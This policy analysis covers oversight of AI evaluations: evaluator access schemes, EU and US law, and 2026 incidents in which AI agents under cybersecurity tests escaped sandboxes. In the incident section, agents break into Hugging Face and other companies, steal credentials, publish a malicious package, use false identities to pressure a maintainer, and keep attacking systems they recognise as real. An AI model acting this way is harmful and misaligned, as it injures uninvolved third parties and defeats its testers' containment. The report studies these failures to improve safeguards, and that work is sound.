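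Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was redacted.

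The restriction on architectural details comes from concern about evaluators who work for several companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the team separate, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material. A strict ban on sharing architectural details would be hard to combine with white-box access, because a raw list of activations reveals the model's width. One way around this would be to return only a limited number of probe readings.

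Other evaluators get less access than METR, the only organisation in the top tier of a three-tier system that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Unlike AL1 to AL3, these tiers also set how freely evaluators can publish, which may matter as much to the public as depth of access. Readers get less assurance from an evaluator who has full access but needs permission to publish than from one who has less access but can report everything they see.

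The right to publish was also the hardest point to negotiate. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could say because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then softened its position, according to a person familiar with the talks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* mentions that OpenAI promised a similar approach but describes no arrangement in operation.

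Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike banks, which cannot pick their regulators, Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators. The arrangements also differ in scale. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so some things will go unreviewed, and he would treat their findings as results from a pilot program.

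Krell's objection applies to any conclusion that Anthropic's practices are sound overall. It applies less to findings of specific faults, since six people with good access can certainly find some. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A list of what the team had no time to examine would help readers just as much, because if the report didn't mention a risk, they could tell whether METR had looked for it and found nothing.

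## Harm done in the course of testing

Between April and July 2026, AI models under test attacked computer systems belonging to people uninvolved in the tests. Evaluations are tools for revealing information about models, so these attacks contradict the premise that using such tools harms no one. The premise may still hold for tools that never give a model the means to act.

### Stored activations and live agents

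Saved activations are a file of numbers, and a researcher can apply a probe to them without running the model. The model therefore can't take any harmful action during the test, however dangerous it is. The researcher may still draw a wrong conclusion or let the file leak.

An agent is a model connected to software that gives it a task, runs its commands on a computer, and shows it each result before it writes the next command. If that computer can reach the internet, a command can change a stranger's system before any person has read it.

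In a simulated conversation, only the testers read what the model writes. Developers can also have a second model invent the result of each command. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, for which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. The model tried to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other organisations' systems, but it harmed nobody because the sandbox and the systems were simulated.

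This experiment acted on a model by retraining it to behave badly, yet it did less damage than some routine evaluations that year. This kind of harm depends less on whether a tool reveals something about a model or acts on it than on whether anything carries out the model's commands and what those commands can affect.

### Why testers reduce safeguards

Companies run classifiers alongside released models to block activities such as writing malware. Like refusals, these classifiers can hide an ability from a capability test, so testers often switch them off. The models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) ran without classifiers but kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only versions. OpenAI also reduced its models' refusals for the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

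Cybersecurity tests also add to the risk of harm because they involve difficult, open-ended tasks that reward persistence and improvisation, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times.

Some of the missing protections might not have interfered with the measurement had they been in place. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later experiment that measured how often a model attacked computer infrastructure during the same evaluation. Giving the model the system prompt and surrounding software of a released product could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. A model instructed to stay within bounds may still be able to solve its assigned task. To confirm that the instruction does not interfere with the test, OpenAI would have to show that scores on properly solved tasks stay the same.

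### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran this test itself, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they could install software through an internal service. They found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also misused several accounts on other services.

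Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI (2026) had first reported that the models wanted the test's solutions. Many agents already had the hidden text but believed the scorer would reject it because they had not obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the text was obtained, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

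Many of the tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July, after the internal service failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. Staff made repairs, and testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

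Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July.

The independent investigation confirms only part of this account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that they noted any redaction that removed something important to their conclusions. Their remit excluded OpenAI's response, so the evidence about who knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI.

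### Tests run with Irregular

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The tests used environments built by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

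Four of the runs involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

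Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified all three cases by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations, but it had reached only two of the organisations when it published its findings on 30 July. Neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incidents dated from April, so a victim could have gone about three months without a warning.

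Other developers had similar problems with Irregular's tests. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. He also records that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during an Irregular test. Google confirmed this only after the other developers had disclosed their incidents. OpenAI reports that its models also reached the internet in an Irregular test that was meant to be isolated.

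Irregular acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was unintentionally available and that some models took offensive action in the real world. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the firm normally checks whether a fictional target shares its name with a real company, but failed to in the case involving Opus 4.7.

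The full extent is unclear. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Irregular gave no total count of cases, and it argued that the disclosed ones were not materially separate because they came from a single evaluation scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three different scenarios. Even if one mistake explains every case, several developers depended on the same supplier, and each developer's own checks missed the problem.

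### AISI's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to test agents under conditions like those of a real attacker, so it left internet access on and had the developers' cybersecurity classifiers switched off, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It tested seven models on simulated computer networks in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

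Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of Sol's 35 (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would take such actions elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

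In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases this depended on people being alert.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing its account on 4 August. It also worked with GitHub to inform the users involved and contacted other affected parties. The agents used a route that AISI had left open, so they did not break out of the sandbox. AISI had judged the open route acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

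### What testers changed

Anthropic kept external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models on hold while it strengthened its controls, and briefly paused internal ones too. Both had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, blocked access to the research model behind most of the attack, and allowed other work to resume case by case.

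| What had gone wrong | New measure |
|---|---|
| Internet access was open by mistake | Anthropic: no access by default, and a check before every evaluation |
| Internet access was open on purpose | AISI: staff must justify access instead of granting it by default |
| The sandbox had unknown flaws | Anthropic: the model first tries to escape, offline and under close supervision; OpenAI: two independent layers of network isolation |
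| Some tasks were impossible | Anthropic and AISI: a check that each task can be solved |
| Prompts set no clear limits | Anthropic: every prompt states the permitted targets and actions |
| Nobody was watching the runs | Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI: monitoring while the test runs |
| Staff let a suspicious run continue | OpenAI: for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |

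Testers changed their incident reporting less. Anthropic's practices require a monitor to alert a person when a model exceeds its limits, but do not cover warning victims. OpenAI plans to specify who makes decisions about notifying affected parties.

In an August letter about Meta's incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish why an agent misbehaved and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

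### Supervision or better containment

These incidents could be a reason to give evaluations the same authorisation and supervision as deployment. A model under test often has fewer safeguards than a released one, and its abilities are less well understood. The people it might harm have not agreed to take part. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

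Equal supervision can't mean identical safeguards, because a classifier that blocks all hacking would invalidate a test of hacking. A monitor that stops only attacks on targets outside the test need not affect the score.

The alternative view is that the incidents were failures of containment rather than measurement, and that heavy rules would mainly reduce testing. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents, though perhaps not with stronger models. It also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet. Both companies have an interest in blaming containment, because a wrong setting is easier to fix than a model's behaviour. By the end of August, Anthropic also blamed two alignment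 problems: the models reasoned in ways that let them go on believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered its incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

Less testing would also have drawbacks. Anthropic's pause prevented outsiders from running cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models for up to five and a half weeks. In AISI's test, an agent deceived real people without being told to, and it would be worse to discover such behavior after a model's release.

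Serious incidents were also rare in Anthropic's review, at six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But evaluators run so many tests that rare events matter. If each run independently carried that risk, 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of producing at least one break-in:

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.35

The runs are not really independent, because one wrong setting can expose all the runs that share it.

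Poor containment explains the Irregular cases well, but people also made bad decisions in the other two. OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue, and AISI kept applying an old internet access policy to much more capable models. Even with a stronger sandbox, someone needs the authority and the duty to decide when to stop a test and which models are too capable for the sandbox.

That authorisation could apply to the testing environment rather than to each test. Once a responsible person had approved a sandbox, evaluators could run many tests in it, and would need fresh approval only to add internet access, remove further safeguards or test a much more capable model. The same rule should cover developers' internal tests. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so a rule only for outside evaluators would not have covered it and would have made independent checks harder.

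Penalties could also deter companies from looking for incidents they would be punished for. Anthropic discovered its incidents only by searching old records. Wijk and colleagues admit that they considered whether their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, though they stand by its conclusions. A rule could require developers to review their test records and warn victims promptly, and reserve its heaviest penalties for concealment.

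### Methods that run no agent

If regulators supervised the use of every tool that reveals how a model works or what it can do as they would a deployment, a researcher might need approval to run a probe on saved activations. That requirement would have prevented none of these incidents. A rule based on containment would exempt such work, apart from requiring researchers to protect the data, and so would supervision limited to tests in which a model can act. Neither view gives a good reason to burden passive examination.

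The exemption should depend on what the researcher does, because some interpretability work involves live agents. If a researcher records activations from an agent at work, that run needs containment, even though the later analysis does not. Steering an agent to suppress its awareness of being tested needs at least as much containment as an ordinary test, since Opus 4.6 misbehaved more when Anthropic did this. Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents combines both kinds of work, examining the models' internal states and rerunning the models with changes to their surroundings.

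Studying stored records can still involve a live agent if a researcher uses one to read them. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of their analysis of more than a thousand very long transcripts. Those transcripts included messages that had drawn other agents into the attack. An agent that reads such material, or helps to analyse stored activations, needs limits on what it can access.

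## What existing law requires

Few of the laws on advanced AI models regulate evaluation or interpretability tools directly. Most place duties on developers, such as testing their models, reporting the results or letting outsiders examine them. None distinguishes revealing tools from acting tools, though a few provisions come close.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU has the most detailed rules. *Article 55* of its AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones on the market. Their developers must evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. These duties have applied since August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later, such as demanding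 information or access to a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act leaves the details to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose wording Charnock and colleagues tried to match to their access levels. Signing the Code is voluntary and does not guarantee that a developer complies with the Act. Developers who don't sign can show compliance in other ways. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, includes a statement by the experts who led the drafting that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the chapter's obligations.

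Signatories agree to test for four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code's examples of suitable methods include question sets, red-teaming and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault they can study. The examples don't include interpretability, so a developer could probably comply without using a probe.

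The Code's treatment of fine-tuning, the standard acting tool, depends on its purpose. Developers can use it to make a model safer, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests. Evaluators can use it to bring out abilities that are hidden in the ordinary model, or to test the developer's safeguards by attacking them. The Code calls for evaluators to match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about. If those attackers could fine-tune the model, as anyone can with open weights, an evaluation that never altered the model would probably fall short. For some models, the Code therefore makes fine-tuning a practically necessary part of measurement.

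### What the regulator and the public receive

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends a detailed report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's risks and describes how the evaluators designed and scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities. Only national security law can justify redactions. If a developer had tested a helpful-only copy on biology questions, the AI Office would learn how that copy performed and how it compared with the safeguarded model.

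The report must also contain at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is very few. If 5% of a model's answers revealed a problem, the chance that five random samples would include one of them is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

With 60 samples the chance would be about 95%. The Code partly makes up for this by also requiring developers to include any record of a test that materially affects their understanding of a risk, and by letting the AI Office ask for a larger random sample.

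The public gets much less information. Signatories publish a summary of the report if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary need only describe the results at a high level, so test questions can stay private, but an outsider could rarely repeat a test from it alone.

Articles 55 and 78 of the Act bar the authorities from disclosing trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. This matters because the reports may contain hazardous answers as well as commercial secrets. Developers must also tell the AI Office about changes that materially affect the wider risks from AI. The Code's examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models, and new designs that make models much more capable or efficient. Hobbhahn and Chan advised researchers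 to show such findings to a few trusted people before publishing them, and the AI Office now has a comparable role.

Signatories agree to update their report when they have reason to think their case for a model's safety no longer holds. This can happen because the model has changed, for example through further training, or because evaluation methods have improved enough to suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. A published interpretability method that exposed a common flaw in safety tests could therefore oblige several companies to reassess their models, even if they had never used the method.

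### Outside evaluators under the Code

The Code's Appendix 3.5 commits signatories to having qualified outsiders evaluate a model alongside their own staff, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. A public call open for 20 business days counts as such a search. A developer that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

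Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators should receive access that includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, the model's raw output scores, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version. The words "as appropriate" leave the developer considerable discretion, and under the Code it should also weigh the security risks of deeper access. The appendix makes no general distinction between reading a model's internals and changing them. It lists activations beside helpful-only versions, which developers usually make by retraining.

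A separate provision, Measure 3.5, covers testing after release. Signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning from either. The list does not include activations or gradients. An evaluator checking an interpretability claim about a closed model would therefore have a stronger case for access before release than after it, even though more people would be relying on the model after release.

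The rules on publication are stronger after release. A developer agrees not to sue evaluators or cut off their accounts because of their tests or findings, provided that they meet conditions such as not deliberately endangering public safety or using their findings to threaten anyone. Evaluators must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, under which the developer can delay publication by no more than 30 business days. A longer delay is possible in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase systemic risk.

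The Code sets no such limit for evaluations before release. Developers send outside evaluators' reports to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators control the publication of their findings. But evaluators who need confidential information must first agree to protect it, and a broad agreement could limit what they can publish. This allows arrangements like the bottom tier of Anthropic's scheme, in which evaluators need the company's approval.

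The Code also covers accidents like those that happened during tests in 2026. A signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so if the attack met the definition of a serious incident, the report would have been due by 25 July. These reports go to public authorities, and the Code's incident provisions don't separately require signatories to warn victims. The lack of such a requirement was also the weak point in the measures that testers adopted after the accidents.

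### California's SB 53

California relies more on publication and less on inspection. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The act's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million.

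These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved, if at all. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to describe what they do.

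Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. They cannot redact material just to keep a test useful. This causes few problems now because a summary need not include test questions, but it would matter if a later law required fuller disclosure.

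California's government receives less information than its European counterpart. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The Act does not require developers to send the state their full evaluation results for each release, and it gives outside evaluators no right of access.

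SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they "deploy" a model. Giving an outsider access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a company can give an evaluator early access without triggering its release obligations. The exemption also covers outsiders who mainly help develop the model, such as a contractor who fine-tunes it before release, so it is not specific to interpretability and evaluation tools.

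Under SB 53, changing a model can have legal consequences that examining it does not. The computing power used for fine-tuning counts towards the Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve its reasoning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would bring the model within the Act. A substantial modification to a released model also requires a new report. Running a capability test or a probe does not add to the total or require a new report. These rules are the closest SB 53 comes to treating revealing and acting tools differently, but they do not affect who can publish or use a tool.

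Under the Act, reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act excludes deception that happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without that exclusion, developers could have to file a report every time a good test for deception worked, which would give them a reason to run weaker tests.

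It is unclear how this rule would apply to the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluation was meant to bring out hacking ability, and the task did not involve deceiving OpenAI, so the exclusion probably would not apply. But someone would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the incident revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most other kinds of reportable incident require death or injury, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported any from its tests. A model could therefore break into several companies during an evaluation without clearly triggering a report under SB 53.

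The Act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that published only its most reassuring biology scores might break this rule. The rule probably would not cover entering a specially tuned model on a general leaderboard, as Meta did with Llama 4, because the score had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

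### Voluntary verification in California

California has since added rules for the people who check AI companies, through two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations". The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

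According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for designating verifiers. The law explicitly does not require any company to hire one. It also gives verifiers no right to see a model's activations, weights or anything else, so what they can examine will depend on their contracts. Companies might still want an audit because it could help them in a lawsuit over harm, where the law makes it relevant but not conclusive evidence.

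The law defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit could show that a developer ran every test it promised in its framework without showing that the tests were any good. The designation criteria go somewhat further by requiring the agency to consider whether a verifier can assess the risks of an AI system and explain its methods.

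California lets a company pay its verifier as long as the fee is a reasonable market rate and does not depend on the result. The European Code's definition of an independent evaluator seems stricter because it rules out financial dependence. An organisation that earned most of its income from one developer, at market rates, might satisfy California's rule on fees but not the European definition. California's agency could still reject the organisation if its relationship with the developer affected its judgment.

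SB 813 is unusual in requiring disclosure from evaluators themselves. Each verifier must send the state an annual report with summaries of its standards and methods. It can redact the report for the same reasons a developer can under SB 53, which do not include keeping a test useful. A verifier that keeps its test questions secret could probably describe its method in general terms, or argue that the questions were a trade secret.

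### New York, Illinois and voluntary agreements

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, which it closely follows after amendments, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires annual independent audits from 2028. Mandatory audits would give outsiders a firmer position than California's voluntary scheme, but not necessarily deep access to models, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures by reading documents and interviewing staff.

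The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, also provides for external auditors, internal controls and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that refused to let its auditor examine a model would be breaking its commitment but not violating any law.

Government testing in the UK and the US also depends on developers' agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise has no regulation to enforce, according to a statement by the European Code's drafters. Both institutes have still obtained access that few outsiders get, probably helped by their expertise, their security arrangements and the companies' wish for good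 relations with governments. But a developer that expected an embarrassing result could offer less access next time, whereas the European Commission can demand access and fine a company that refuses.

### Testing without an invitation

All these arrangements apply to evaluators chosen by a developer or a government. A researcher who tests a closed model on their own initiative has less protection. The first difficulty is usually the AI company's terms of service, which commonly forbid reverse engineering and attempts to bypass safeguards. Those terms would cover Carlini and colleagues' method for extracting part of a model, and also an ordinary red-teaming prompt. A company can close the account of anyone who breaks the terms, and might sue.

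Closing accounts is the more common response. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen tested whether image generators reproduced copyrighted characters. Midjourney banned Southen's account during the testing, and he had to open new ones to continue.

Computer misuse law is a more serious but less likely threat. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the second offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer had searched a licence plate database in exchange for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he had permission to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. By similar reasoning, a paying customer who sends forbidden prompts to a chatbot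 probably commits no crime. Someone who returns under a new name after a ban is in a weaker position, because the company has withdrawn permission.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Companies can still bring civil claims under the Act. The policy also covers only testing for security flaws, which might well include jailbreaks but might not include a model's racial bias or flattery. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access a crime, and Parliament passed it without a specific defence for good-faith research.

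US copyright law adds a further risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one already protects some security research. In 2024, researchers asked for another to cover testing generative AI for bias and other harms. The Librarian refused, following the Copyright Office's finding that the researchers' main difficulties came from companies' control over their own services and accounts, which an exemption from section 1201 would not have changed. The refusal does not mean that such testing is illegal.

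In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose two protections that would address the problem more directly. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. They would also promise not to close these researchers' accounts, and an independent body could help decide who qualifies. The proposal depends on companies' consent, but it covers the two measures they are most likely to take against researchers.

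The European Code's commitment against retaliation resembles this proposal, but it seems to cover only evaluators who receive access under the Code. Developers publish the criteria for choosing those evaluators and decide which applicants meet them. An uninvited researcher who used an ordinary account to find the same fault might not be protected.

These laws depend mainly on whether the owner has given permission, and none depends on whether a tool only inspects a model or changes it. This favours research on open models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a researcher can probe, steer or retrain it without asking anyone. The same researcher might lose an account for sending a closed model a few hundred unusual prompts, even though the prompts don't change the model.

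### The controls on intrusion software

Governments have tried to regulate software tools by function before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2013) that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technologies whose export they will control. Each member puts the lists into its own law. In December 2013 the group added tools connected with "intrusion software", mainly because companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

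Intrusion software was software designed to avoid detection by a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections. It also had to extract or change data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside. The lists controlled the systems for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

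Security researchers objected that this described much of their work. A researcher who discovers a flaw often writes a short program that exploits it, to prove that the flaw is real. The program does what intrusion software does, so explaining to a foreign company how it works could count as exporting controlled knowledge. The same problem applied to penetration testing tools and to conversations between colleagues at one company's offices in different countries.

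The lists also exempted information that was already public. A researcher could therefore publish a flaw to everyone, including attackers, without a licence, but might need one to warn the affected company privately, which is the usual first step in computer security.

When the US proposed its own version of the controls in 2015, it received almost 300 comments, many of them critical. It did not adopt the proposal and went back to the other members to renegotiate. Also in 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan, citing the difficulty of complying with the controls. Participants in the contest revealed flaws so that companies could fix them.

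In December 2017 the members revised the text to exempt the sharing of technical knowledge for "vulnerability disclosure", which means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. They also exempted "cyber incident response", the exchange of necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. They narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". The US brought its version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

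The 2013 text described what software does to a computer, but attackers and defenders often do the same things. The operation criterion for AI tools has the same weakness. An equivalent rule on software that defeats an AI model's safeguards would cover both the tools that strip refusals from open models and the red-teaming software from Maple and colleagues. The 2017 revision left the definition largely intact and added exemptions based on why people share knowledge and with whom. The reason and the recipient can be easier to establish than a tool's general purpose, since a message to a vendor's security team has an identifiable recipient.

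The same exemption would work unevenly for AI. A researcher could safely report a jailbreak to the developer of a hosted model, but a report about an open-weight model may have no suitable recipient, since nobody can repair all the downloaded copies. The exemption would also do little for tests that hold developers to account. If an evaluator found that a company had exaggerated its model's safety, the people who most needed to know might be journalists, customers or regulators, who could not fix it.

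The episode is weaker evidence about how much harm a badly drafted rule does. Most of the comments in 2015 predicted damage to research and came from people and companies that the rule would have affected. The contest in Japan is only one example of actual harm. Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016, which is some evidence that the controls could reach their intended targets. Neither example shows whether the revised controls reduced abusive sales or whether the exemptions let some through.

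Unlike most of the rules proposed for AI tools, export controls govern the transfer of goods and knowledge across borders and exempt published information, so the Wassenaar experience has little bearing on how deeply an evaluator should be able to examine a model. Intrusion software is a fairly narrow category, whereas hospitals, banks and universities routinely use fine-tuning. A rule that defined acting tools by how they operate would probably affect far more ordinary work than the 2013 controls did.

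### The main instruments compared

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required testing | State-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing | None specified; large developers must publish and follow their own framework | None |
| Disclosure | Full report to the AI Office; summary to the public where needed | Public framework and summaries; confidential summaries of internal risks to the state | Verifiers report their methods to the state each year |
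| What may be withheld | From the public: details of safeguards and commercial secrets; from the AI Office: only what national security law requires | Trade secrets and material affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security, with an explanation | The same as SB 53 |
| Outsiders' access | Evaluation before release, with exceptions; free access to some versions afterwards | No right of access | Whatever the contract allows |
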